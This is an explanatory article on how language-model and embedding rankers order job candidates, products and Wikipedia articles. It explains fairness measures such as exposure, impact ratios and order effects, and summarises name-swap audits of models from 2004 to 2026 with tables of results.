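# Bias and unfairness when language models rank job candidates and products

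## How language models rank, and how unfairness in a ranking is measured

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can also answer questions, follow instructions and compare texts, and companies use it to rank things by comparing their descriptions. A recruiter enters a job description and gets back a list of candidates, or a shopper asks for a good kettle and gets back three product names. A language-model ranker is any system that uses such a model to order people, documents or products. The term also covers embedding models, which developers build from language models to turn a text into a long list of numbers.

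People call a ranking unfair for at least two reasons. One is that someone's place may depend on something that should not count, such as a name that suggests a race or a sex. The other is that one group may get far more attention than another across the whole list, even though no single placement looks wrong. Each problem has its own tests, some from labour economists, who have spent decades sending made-up applications to human employers, and others from information retrieval, the study of search engines.

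### Where rankers are in use, and why one place can matter

Employers that use AI in human resources (HR) use it most in recruiting. SHRM, the American HR association, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. Of these, 39% worked at organisations whose HR function had adopted AI, and 27% reported its use in recruiting. Among extra-large organisations, 60% had adopted AI in HR. Seven of the ten most common uses were recruiting tasks, and résumé screening and candidate matching were among the common uses (SHRM, 2026). These figures cover all kinds of AI and do not separate out language models used for ranking.

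Hiring managers report heavier use, though mostly with a person still involved. Nearly 80% of those in a 2026 survey by the careers company Resume Genius used AI somewhere in recruitment, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*. In the survey, 19% said AI screens out candidates by rules that people set, and only 6% said it can advance or reject people with limited human review. But if a recruiter reads only the top of a ranked list, the ranking determines most of the rejections, even when the recruiter makes every final decision.

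*Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the site's job search and people search narrow their results in stages. The system first compares the query with an index that can hold a billion entries and retrieves a pool of likely matches. A small language model then re-scores only the top 250, so it never scores a person who ranked 251st in the first step. Finally, business rules adjust the result.

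*Mira-Embeddings-V1* (Liang and Cao, 2026) treats recruiters' limited reading time as the central constraint and tunes its ranker to move suitable candidates into the part of the list that someone will read. On 300 real job descriptions, this raised the share of suitable candidates who appeared in the first 50 places from 69% to 78%, which still left more than a fifth of the suitable candidates in the pool below 50th place. Shops face a similar problem with products, and *MemRerank* (2026) uses a language model to reorder them, with a short memory of what the shopper has liked before.

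### Five ways to put candidates in order

In pointwise ranking the model sees one item at a time, and the system sorts the items by score. LinkedIn's ranker works like this. Each prompt contains the query, some facts about the searcher and a single candidate, and it poses a yes-or-no question about relevance. The system does not need a written answer. It reads off the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as its first word and uses that as a score. (The same model also predicts what users will do, such as click, apply or send a message, so a place in the results partly reflects other people's expected behaviour.)

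*Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) extends the trick to grades from 1 to 5. The score is the expected grade:

score = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + 3·p(3) + 4·p(4) + 5·p(5)

where p(k) is the probability the model gives to grade k. Suppose one candidate has probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the grades 3, 4 and 5. The score is 4.1. A rival with 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 scores 4.0. Both would receive a 4 if the model had to write down one grade, but one now stands above the other, and the recruiter sees only the order.

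Pairwise ranking puts two items in each prompt and asks which is better. *Enhancing Transformer-Based Rerankers with Synthetic Data and LLM-Based Supervision* (2025) notes that these comparisons can be more precise than separate scores but require more computation. Comparing every pair among 100 candidates takes 4,950 prompts, or 9,900 if the system asks about each pair in both orders. Engineers therefore often use a sorting algorithm, which needs only some of the comparisons and infers the rest.

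In listwise ranking, the model receives a whole list and returns it in order. Long lists are hard for models to rank, so systems split them into smaller batches. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) describes two common ways to do this. With a sliding window, the model orders a batch near the bottom of the list, moves the best items into the next batch up, and repeats this until it reaches the top. In a tournament, the model compares items in small groups, then compares the winners with each other.

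Current work on hiring uses all of these methods. *Overview of the TalentCLEF 2026* (2026) reports on a research competition on matching people to jobs, in which one team judged every candidate separately and also tried a tournament. *ConFit v3* (2026) trained a model to order résumés in lists, with several passes over each list, and the model matched people to jobs better than prompting GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5 did. The method may also affect an audit, since a profile could be rated differently alone than beside rivals. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), a study of freelancers on the platform Malt, therefore scored profiles one by one with Gemini Flash 2.0 and then repeated the analysis with groups of three.

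Embedding retrieval involves no question and no answer. A model converts the job description into a vector q and each résumé into a vector d, and the system ranks the résumés by closeness, usually the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

cosine similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Vector retrieval needs little enough computation to run over millions of profiles, so it tends to come first in the pipeline. Any detail in a profile's text can shift its vector slightly, including the person's name or college. Later stages can reorder only the profiles that retrieval passes on, so errors at this stage are hard to notice or correct.

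In an open request, a user asks an assistant to recommend something, such as a laptop or a law firm, without supplying a list of options. The model produces both the candidates and their order from what it learned in training and sometimes from a web search. Omissions are harder to audit here than in résumé screening, where a researcher can count which applicants missed the shortlist. To identify what the model left out, the researcher needs an outside reference list, such as the brands on sale in a country.

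### Order effects and circular choices

A ranker should give the same answer whatever the order of its input, but language models often do not. An order effect is a model's tendency to favour an item because of its position in the prompt. It can arise whenever a prompt contains more than one item, so pointwise scoring largely avoids it. Pairwise comparisons can also contradict each other. A model may pick A over B, B over C, and then C over A, so no ranking of the three fits all its answers.

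*LLM-RankFusion* (Zeng, Tendolkar and colleagues, 2024) measured both faults in nine models, from Flan-T5 to GPT-4. It used 43 search queries with 100 text passages each and asked the models about every pair of passages in both orders. The model had to reply A for the passage shown first or B for the one shown second. Without an order effect, the two letters would score equally on average. On a scale from 0 (balanced) to 1 (one letter gets the entire score), the imbalance was 0.09 for GPT-4, 0.92 for Llama-3-70B and 1.00 for Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral leaned towards the first passage and Llama towards the second.

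Zeng and colleagues counted a pair as a tie when the model's answer changed with the order of the two items. They then counted circles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. GPT-4 produced about 79 circles per query, out of about 161,700 possible groups of three. Gemma-7B produced fewer than one, but it was not more consistent, since it also had more than 13,000 groups per query in which A tied with B and B tied with C, yet C beat A. A model that mostly answers by position produces few circles because it has few firm preferences.

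Circular preferences are rare, but a sorting algorithm can magnify their effect, because it assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Zeng and colleagues showed this by starting from the reverse of the ranking that each model's full set of comparisons implied. With bubblesort, which compares neighbours and swaps them, GPT-4's ranking quality fell from 72 to 40 on a scale where 100 is ideal, and Llama-3-8B's fell from 65 to 13. With heapsort, which compares items in a different pattern, GPT-4 lost less than one point. The models are now old and the texts were search passages rather than résumés, but the mechanism is general, so a programmer's choice of sorting algorithm can determine who ranks at the top.

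A system can partly correct for order effects by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the probabilities, or by building several rankings and merging them by points for each place, as in some elections. Both methods require extra computation. An order effect becomes a bias against women or Black applicants when the input order is related to group, as it may be when a database lists people by surname or passes on the order from an earlier, biased stage. Auditors also have to keep order effects out of their results. *Do Large Language Models Rank Fairly?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared articles from two groups by giving the model each pair twice, with the positions reversed the second time. Later experiments have measured order effects on job candidates and on products in online shops.

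### The name-swap audit

Researchers can seldom tell from real hiring records whether an employer discriminates, because employers see things about applicants that are missing from the data, and these could explain any difference between groups. Some economists instead sent matched pairs of actors to interviews. But no two actors match in everything, and actors who know a study's purpose may unintentionally help produce the expected result. Written applications avoid both problems. In a name-swap audit, researchers send otherwise identical applications under names that readers associate with different races or genders, then compare how often each kind of name gets a reply.

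In the best-known version, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan took résumés of real job seekers in Boston and Chicago and altered them so that they no longer described real people. From Massachusetts birth records, they chose names far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested, and dropped a few names that failed this check. Between July 2001 and May 2002 they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical and customer-service jobs. They sent most employers four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name.

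Of the 4,870 résumés, those with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%. The callback gap, the difference between the two rates, was 3.2 percentage points. A white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience. A stronger résumé raised the rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, so better credentials did not close the gap.

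In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters scaled up the design to examine individual companies. They applied for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each of 108 of the largest US employers, with each company's jobs in different counties. Each job normally received four pairs of applications, with one Black-sounding and one white-sounding name in each pair. They sent 83,643 applications in total. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 23.0% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

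Companies varied widely around the average. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was close to zero, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, with a typical spread between companies of 2.7 points. Averaging across many language models or kinds of job can likewise lead to a finding of "no bias" when opposite biases have cancelled out.

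Both studies have limits that also apply to tests of software. They measured callbacks rather than job offers. A name signals race only to readers who make the association, and it may also suggest social class, though neither team found much evidence that class explained the replies. Most Black Americans also do not have a distinctively Black name.

Moving the method to language models is straightforward. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design of Kline and colleagues and put a model in the employer's place. Each prompt contained a real job posting and one invented profile, with an instruction to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. The gap is

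callback gap = (share of "yes" for white names − share of "yes" for Black names) × 100

so that a positive number means an advantage for white names. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, and only the pairs with one "yes" and one "no" contribute to the gap.

Testing a language model for bias is easier than testing an employer, because the tester can show it the same vacancy thousands of times without raising suspicion. The test is less realistic, though, because a one-word verdict on a single profile is quite different from a recruiter's ranked list. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) come closer to such a list in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They rank altered résumés by embedding and record how many places each applicant moves and whether the move takes the applicant across the shortlist cutoff.

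### Exposure and the impact ratio

A name-swap audit asks what happens to one person under two names. To describe how a whole list treats two groups, researchers use exposure: the attention an item can expect at its rank. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, gave the idea its usual form. Attention falls off quickly as a reader moves down a list, and a common way to model the fall is to give each rank the weight

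weight = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

which comes to 1 for rank 1, 0.63 for rank 2, 0.50 for rank 3 and 0.43 for rank 4. A group's exposure is the average weight of its members. If the system varies its order from one search to the next, each weight counts in proportion to how often the item appears at that rank.

In a list of four, suppose group A holds ranks 1 and 2 and group B holds ranks 3 and 4. Group A's average exposure is (1 + 0.63) / 2, or about 0.82, and group B's is (0.50 + 0.43) / 2, or about 0.47. Dividing B's average by A's gives an exposure ratio of 0.57, so a member of B can expect little more than half the attention that a member of A gets. Wang and colleagues use the same ratio for language models, dividing the exposure of the protected group (the group that the test singles out for comparison) by that of the other group. A ratio of 1.0 means equal exposure.

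Tiny differences in merit can produce gaps of this size. Singh and Joachims imagine three men and three women who apply for a programming job. The men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and the women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, where a score of 0.77 means that 77% of employers would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by score puts the men in the top three places. Their average exposure is 0.71 and the women's is 0.39, which is 45% less, although their average scores differ by only 0.03. (Singh and Joachims give the shortfall as 30%, which is roughly the difference in percentage points.) Merit scores are often based on people's past judgements, and Singh and Joachims note in a footnote that prejudice among 3% of employers could account for the entire 0.03 difference.

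The weights are a convention. A recruiter who stops after ten résumés gives the eleventh no attention, but the formula still gives it a weight of 0.28. The impact ratio is a better fit for shortlists with a hard cutoff. It is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. If a system advances 20 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies set out in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8, like this one, is a warning sign.

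This rule of thumb can flag a fair system or pass an unfair one. With only 100 people in each group, a gap of 20 against 30 would turn up by chance about one time in ten even if the system treated everybody alike. The contact rates that Kline and colleagues found, 23.0% and 25.1%, give an impact ratio of 0.92, which passes comfortably, although their experiment leaves almost no doubt that the name alone reduced replies to Black applicants. The ratio from Bertrand and Mullainathan's callbacks is 0.67, the same as in the invented example. The result also depends on the cutoff. In the list of four above, the ratio is 0 for a shortlist of two, which contains nobody from group B, and 1 for a shortlist of four, although the ranking is the same.

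### Definitions of fairness that pull apart

The research uses three standards of fairness. Equal treatment means candidates who differ only in their group get the same results, which a name-swap audit tests. Equal exposure means groups receive the same average attention, whatever their qualifications. Exposure in proportion to merit allows a better-qualified group more attention, but only as much more as its merit warrants.

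US employment law uses a different distinction, between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms one group more. Kline and colleagues give an example of each from lawsuits brought in 2019 by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law. The disparate treatment suit involved a retail chain whose staff had told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for its sales jobs. The disparate impact suit involved a trucking firm that required a physical abilities test, which allegedly shut out more women.

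Research on ranking uses both legal terms with different meanings, so a ranker that meets a constraint named after one of them does not necessarily comply with the law. Singh and Joachims call proportional exposure a "disparate treatment" constraint, and they use "disparate impact" for a rule that clicks be proportional to merit. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) calls the label "disparate impact" misleading here because the measure includes a judgement of relevance that the legal concept lacks.

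A small example shows how much the standards differ. Two applicants from group A have merit scores of 0.80 and 0.79, and two from group B have 0.78 and 0.77. One ranker sorts by merit without access to names. Another adds 0.05 to group B's scores on every other search, so each group leads half the time.

| Test | Ranker that never sees names | Ranker with a bonus on every other search |
|---|---|---|
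| Same résumé under a different name | Same score: passes | Different score half the time: fails |
| Exposure of B divided by exposure of A | 0.57: fails | 1.00: passes |
| The same ratio, per unit of merit | 0.59: fails | 1.03: very nearly passes |
| Impact ratio for a shortlist of two | 0: fails | 1.00 over many searches: passes |

The ranker with perfect equal treatment fails every group test, and the one that does well on those tests uses group membership to do so. Which failure is worse is a moral and legal question that depends on the facts. In Singh and Joachims' hiring example, where merits are nearly equal, rotating the order to equalise exposure makes the list only about 0.4% less useful to employers. If the women's scores had been 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the same rule would have put an unsuitable applicant in roughly every second place.

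These disagreements also occur in real audits. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, tested an embedding ranker on 100 invented candidates and five jobs, adding signals of sex, age, disability and other traits to the résumés. Scores hardly changed and shortlists stayed within tolerance for every version, but the number of places gained or lost and a measure of ranking quality gave borderline results. One borderline result was for the neutral résumés, which had no added signals, so some of the movement is probably noise.

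## Ranking Wikipedia articles by gender and region

In 2024, Wang and colleagues published the first benchmark for the fairness of language-model rankers, which used Wikipedia articles to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Articles about women and men received almost equal exposure when the models ordered long lists, but when the models chose between two articles at a time, Llama 2 strongly favored articles about women and Mistral favored articles about men.

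### The test data

The articles come from a competition on fair search at TREC, a yearly series of tests for search systems. Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues describe the task in *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023). Volunteers who look after a subject on Wikipedia, such as agriculture, search for articles that need work, and other editors then go through the ranked results. Editors are more likely to improve an article near the top, so a ranker that puts women's biographies low helps keep the quality of those articles poor.

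Wang and colleagues used 44 queries from the 2022 competition and 57 from 2021. Each query had 200 articles, some relevant to it and the rest relevant only to other queries. One test compared women, the protected group, with men. The other two compared non-Europeans, the protected group, with Europeans. The regional split is crude because it puts North America in the protected group along with Africa and Asia, so a ranker that favoured American subjects over European ones would seem to favour the disadvantaged.

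The grouping of candidates follows *Reducing Disparate Exposure in Ranking* (2018), in which a conventional trained ranker exaggerated a bias against women and put them all at the bottom, including the real experts. The language models were given no example rankings, so any bias had to come from what they had already learned. They were also given only the title of each article, which for a biography is a name, because Wang and colleagues reasoned that the models had already learned about the subjects in training. For comparison, the team ran two older neural rankers, MonoT5 and MonoBERT, on the full articles.

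Biographies are convenient for testing rankings for gender bias because Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database, records the gender of nearly all their subjects. Ordinary web text has no such record. Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, found that a common method based on counting gendered words distinguished neutral from gendered passages correctly only 57% of the time on one dataset. GPT-4o correctly labelled 91% of the same passages as male, female or neutral.

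### Why the long lists looked balanced

With a neutral request, the four language models had exposure ratios between 0.93 and 1.03, where 1 means equal exposure for the two groups. The two older rankers had ratios between 0.96 and 1.04. The lowest ratios came from the 2022 location test, in which all four language models gave non-Europeans 4% to 7% less exposure than Europeans.

These numbers make the rankings look more equal than they are, because the weights in the exposure formula fall slowly after the first few places of a long list. If men filled the top 100 places and women the next 100, the exposure ratio would still be 0.66. A ratio of 0.93 is therefore about a fifth of the way from equality (a ratio of 1) to complete separation.

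The sliding window probably mattered too. Wang and colleagues used a window of five articles that moved up one place at a time, so each step kept four articles in the window and left one behind. In a single pass, no article can fall more than four places, and only a few can climb far. *RankLLM* (2025), which describes a software package for such rankers, gives the number of passes needed for a full sort as the length of the list divided by the window size minus the step. Here that is 200 / (5 − 1), or 50 passes. The package makes one pass by default, and Wang and colleagues do not say how many they made.

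*Rank-without-GPT* (2023) observed the effect directly. Many relevant passages stayed "trapped" near their starting positions, although those ranked at the very top came from a wider range of positions. The method that Wang and colleagues adopted, from *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023), also takes any passages the model omits from its answer and adds them at the end in their original order. A ratio near 1 may therefore reflect the input order of the articles as much as the model.

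The accuracy figures fit this explanation. In the gender test, GPT-4 put about 2.5 relevant articles in its first 20 places, the same as the much smaller Mistral 7B, while MonoT5 put 3.7 there. Seeing only titles may also have lowered the language models' accuracy. Wang and colleagues tried Mistral with three other window settings, which gave ratios of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.99 for the chosen one, but those settings would also need many passes to sort the list fully.

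### Choosing between two articles

The pairwise test gave the model one article from each group, either both relevant to the query or both irrelevant. Since relevance gave no reason to rank one above the other, each group should have come first about equally often. The table shows how often the protected group came first, divided by how often the other group did.

| Model | Women / men, relevant | Women / men, irrelevant | Non-European / European, relevant (2022) | Same, irrelevant (2022) | Same, relevant (2021) | Same, irrelevant (2021) |
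|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.02 | 1.66 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 1.49 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | 1.10 | 1.44 | 1.23 | 0.87 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.42 | 0.87 | 1.68 | 1.03 | 1.60 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.87 | 3.16 | 1.51 | 0.67 | 1.80 | 0.69 |

The ratios range from 0.42 to 3.16, and the direction of the preference varies. Three of the four models chose articles about women more often, and the gap was largest when neither article was relevant. Llama 2 chose non-Europeans more often among relevant articles and Europeans more often among irrelevant ones. In a long list that mixes both kinds, these preferences can partly cancel out. The pairwise ratio also has no upper limit, because it divides one count of wins by another, whereas exposure gives some weight even to the article in last place. And group membership can affect a choice between two equally relevant articles more than a choice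 between a good match and a bad one. The pairwise result is more worrying than the exposure result because recruiters face many such near-ties around the cutoff of a shortlist.

The ratios don't show how often a model had a stable preference. In the gender test with relevant articles, GPT-4 ranked the woman first in 25% of cases and the man first in 23%, a total of only 48%. Across all the models and tests, these totals range from 25% to 67%. Wang and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and probably counted a win only if the same article came first both times. They do not state this rule, but their later discussion of "consistent responses" implies it. If so, the remaining cases would be pairs in which the answer changed with the order.

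A model that answered at random would pick the woman both times in 25% of pairs, pick the man both times in another 25%, and give inconsistent answers in the rest. GPT-3.5 came very close to this for relevant articles in the gender test, with shares of 24.5% and 24.1%. Its ratio of 1.02 could therefore reflect either even-handedness or guessing. Llama 2's ratio of 3.16 is harder to attribute to guessing, since the model consistently picked the woman in 29% of irrelevant pairs and the man in only 9%.

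Even this test is weaker evidence than a name-swap audit, because the two articles are about different people. Wang and colleagues illustrate it with the query "Agriculture" and a choice between Hana Meisel, a female agronomist, and Thomas Giles, a male pastoralist. A model given only the names might choose one because its training data included more about that person, or because it associates agronomy with the topic more closely than livestock. If such differences vary with gender in the data, they will look like gender bias. The team also ran each list test only once, so the difference between GPT-4's 0.996 and Mistral's 0.988, which led them to remark that Mistral may be biased, could easily be noise. All four models date from 2023 or earlier and have since been replaced, so the directions in the table are a poor guide to current models.

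### A fix that made the answers less consistent

Wang and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from Mistral 7B. They took about 140,000 pairs from each dataset, balanced the answers so that both groups won equally often, and used LoRA to train a small set of added weights on them. They kept a fifth of the queries for testing. The ratios moved close to 1, but the model gave consistent answers less often when the two articles swapped places. Wang and colleagues consider this a good sign because, they argue, less predictable answers leave less room for systematic bias.

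That is only partly convincing. Choosing at random between two equally relevant articles is fair, but a model whose answer depends on the input order may be following position instead, which lets whoever arranged the input decide the winner. A ranker that always picked the first article shown would favour neither group when each pair was shown in both orders, but it would be useless. The training may have encouraged the model to follow position, because relevance does not predict the right answer in a balanced set of equally relevant pairs. Wang and colleagues report no accuracy figures for the retrained model, so it is unclear whether it could still tell a relevant article from an irrelevant one.

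A system can instead keep the model's judgements and adjust the list afterwards. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) tracks the protected group's exposure while it builds the ranking. Women's share of exposure differed from their share under the standard ranker by far more than chance would explain. This approach makes the correction visible and adjustable, but it gives up equal treatment.

### When the ranking depends on who is asking

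Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt to describe the users as "female", "male", "European" or "Non-European" WikiProject coordinators. "Female" raised GPT-4's exposure ratio for women from 1.00 to 1.26, Mistral's from 0.99 to 1.49 and MonoT5's from 1.00 to 1.94. "Male" changed the language models' ratios much less, to between 0.94 and 0.97. In the 2022 location test, "Non-European" raised GPT-4's ratio for non-Europeans only from 0.93 to 0.94, so Europeans still had more exposure.

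It is hard to say whether any of this is unfair. "Female WikiProject coordinators" may mean women who coordinate a project, or coordinators of one about women. In the second case, including more articles about women is correct.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the rankers served female and European requests better, because more of the top 20 articles for those requests were relevant. MonoT5's top 20 included about ten relevant articles for "female" and fewer than two for "male". But if most of the relevant articles in the test were about women, any ranker that moved women up would have found more relevant articles, and the paper does not report what share were about women. For GPT-3.5 in 2022, the figures were 15.0% for European requests and 14.8% for non-European requests, a negligible difference.

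Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner experiment in *A Study of Implicit Ranking Unfairness in Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a user's history and a set of news stories or jobs to rank, then changed only the user's name, using more than 2,000 popular first names from around the world. A fair ranker would return the same list for every name, but men's names led to more political news and more service jobs, while women's names led to more news about health, art and sport and more medical jobs. Names associated with Black users led to more service jobs and fewer education jobs. In the news test, the rankings also varied with the continent of the university in the user's email address.

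Xu and colleagues compared giving the model a user's name with stating the user's gender, race or continent outright. For gender and race, ranking quality varied two to four times as much between groups with names as with explicit labels. For continent, the variation was about equal. Names also hint at nationality, age and class, so the extra variation may not all come from gender or race. Still, a job site that deletes the gender field but passes on the user's name has not removed the problem.

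The effect can also build up. In a simulation, the user always clicked the top story, which was then added to the history for the next round. Over many rounds the lists for men and women became more different, but men gradually received more news about art, which the first lists had given more often to women.

To reduce the gaps, Xu and colleagues retrained Llama 2 on copies of the same examples with different names. Compared with the best alternative in each test, this cut the variation between groups by a further 1.5% to 21% but lowered accuracy by 0.5% to 4.4%.

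### Does reasoning make a ranker fairer?

Some newer rankers write out their reasoning before judging an article. This could make a lopsided list easier to detect, or give stereotypes more chances to affect the ranking. In *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) compared three rankers that reason with three that do not, using the 2022 TREC articles. Each ranker reordered the top 500 results of an earlier search.

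Their fairness score, called attention-weighted rank fairness, compares the exposure that each group receives in the list with a target:

score = 1 − distance(actual exposure, target exposure)

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. A perfect match scores 1. Ekstrand and colleagues set the target halfway between the groups' shares among the relevant articles and an outside standard. That standard is world population for location and equal shares for gender. If 80% of the relevant biographies were about men, for example, the target for men would be 65%. The organisers called this a compromise between copying Wikipedia's shares, which would reward its existing biases, and demanding equal exposure, which would ignore real differences in relevance.

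For the first ten results, every ranker had a fairness score between 0.33 and 0.35, with or without reasoning, while relevance scores ranged from 0.27 to a perfect 1.00. Fairness stayed at about 0.35 even when Samuel and colleagues started from a nearly ideal list of relevant articles. They conclude that reasoning neither helps nor harms fairness.

The choice of metric may partly explain the result. The overall score is based on combinations of gender, region, occupation, age and other attributes. More than 11 million combinations are possible, and ten articles can cover very few of them. Even a nearly ideal list of relevant articles scores no higher than 0.35, which leaves little room to distinguish between rankers. The statistical test for equivalence also allowed a difference of 0.05, more than twice the spread of the rankers' scores. Entries in the 2022 competition, which ranked 500 articles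 per query, scored 0.44 to 0.52. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) reports scores of 0.62 to 0.83 for the year before, when only continent and gender counted.

When given the nearly ideal list and scored on each attribute separately, MonoT5 got 0.96 for the number of languages an article exists in, 0.90 for gender and 0.83 for the region an article is about. Rank1, a reasoning model, got 0.95, 0.94 and 0.83 on the same attributes. These scores are also fairness multiplied by relevance, but both models had almost perfect relevance, so the differences mostly reflect fairness. All six rankers scored lowest on region.

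Samuel and colleagues suggest that these models do badly on region because articles often do not mention it and because developers trained the models only to judge relevance. A reranker can still sometimes broaden a list. For a query about sailing, a keyword search put seven American boats in its first ten results, and Rank1 moved up traditional craft from Indonesia and Palau. Rank1 could do this only because the keyword search had already found those articles. Also, half of the regional target is based on world population, which Wikipedia's coverage does not match.

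## Name-swap tests on résumés, 2024 to 2026

In a name-swap test, researchers keep a résumé the same and change only the name. This can separate a general preference for women from greater knowledge of a particular woman, either of which could explain a model's choice between two Wikipedia biographies. Most early tests of language models, published in 2024, found that white-sounding names did better, and some found that men's names did too. Most tests of newer chat models have found either no gap or a small advantage for Black-sounding and female names. Part of this change is probably real, but changing the kind of model or the form of the question can also reverse a result.

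### Early tests and embedding models

In 2024, reporters at Bloomberg had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rank job candidates from different groups. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) summarises the results. Black women came first for software engineering jobs in 11% of tests, and Hispanic women came first for human resources jobs twice as often as men. Retail was the only field where no group was at a disadvantage. If eight candidates compete, one man and one woman from each of four ethnic groups, an even split gives each of them 12.5%, so the 11% for Black women is only slightly below an even share.

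Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding retrieval with three models, E5-Mistral, GritLM and SFR-Embedding-Mistral, which led a standard benchmark for open models in April 2024. All three are based on the language model Mistral 7B. The test used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from public collections, in nine occupations that included chief executives, accountants, engineers and schoolteachers.

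The researchers put one of 120 first names at the top of each résumé, each with the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American. For each job description, they shortlisted the 10% of résumés with the closest vectors and checked whether each group's share of the shortlist differed from an equal share by more than chance would explain. They ran 27 tests for each comparison, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations.

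| Comparison | First group did better | Second group did better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White / Black names | 85.1% of tests | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Male / female names | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men / Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women / Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women / Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |
| White men / white women | 18.5% | 25.9% | 55.6% |

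Black men did worst by a wide margin. They lost to white men in every occupation with every model, and usually lost to Black women too. Gender hardly mattered among white names, so a simple preference for men cannot explain most of the apparent advantage of men's names over women's. These percentages are shares of tests, not applicants. The experiment made more than three million comparisons, enough for even a small difference in selection rates to count as a clear result. The 85.1% therefore does not mean that a white applicant beats an equally qualified Black applicant 85% of the time.

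The results also depend on how common the names are. Wilson and Caliskan first chose white names that appear about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a very large text collection, to match the sizes of the two groups in the US population. When they used white names that were as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, and Black names did better in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%. The models may therefore respond more to how familiar a name is than to the race it suggests. Black applicants would still be at a disadvantage if white Americans' names are also more familiar. The second set of names includes Wilbert and Bennie, which may suggest an older person, so age could also have affected the result.

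Résumé length also affected the results. When the researchers cut each résumé to a name and a job title, the share of tests with a gender difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, and all of the increase came from results that favoured women.

In 2026, Yashwant and colleagues tested an embedding ranker and found that swapping names had little effect on scores or shortlists. Their test was too small to show that the pattern found in 2024 has disappeared.

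### Fourteen chat models under one design

In June 2026, Gao and colleagues published a much broader comparison of chat models. They ran their yes-or-no test on 14 models, using 24,024 pairs of Black-sounding and white-sounding names for each. They also tested 13 of the models on 48,048 pairs of a man and a woman. They gave the models only the firm, title, location and posting date for each job.

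Gaps in the table are in percentage points, and a positive gap means an advantage for white or male names. The two middle columns count the pairs in which only one profile got a "yes".

| Model | Release | Race gap | Only white name accepted | Only Black name accepted | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | −0.35 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
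| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | −0.16 | 428 | 467 | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | −0.70 | 404 | 571 | −0.41 |
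| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | −0.40 | 786 | 881 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |

(Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, apparently a year too early.)

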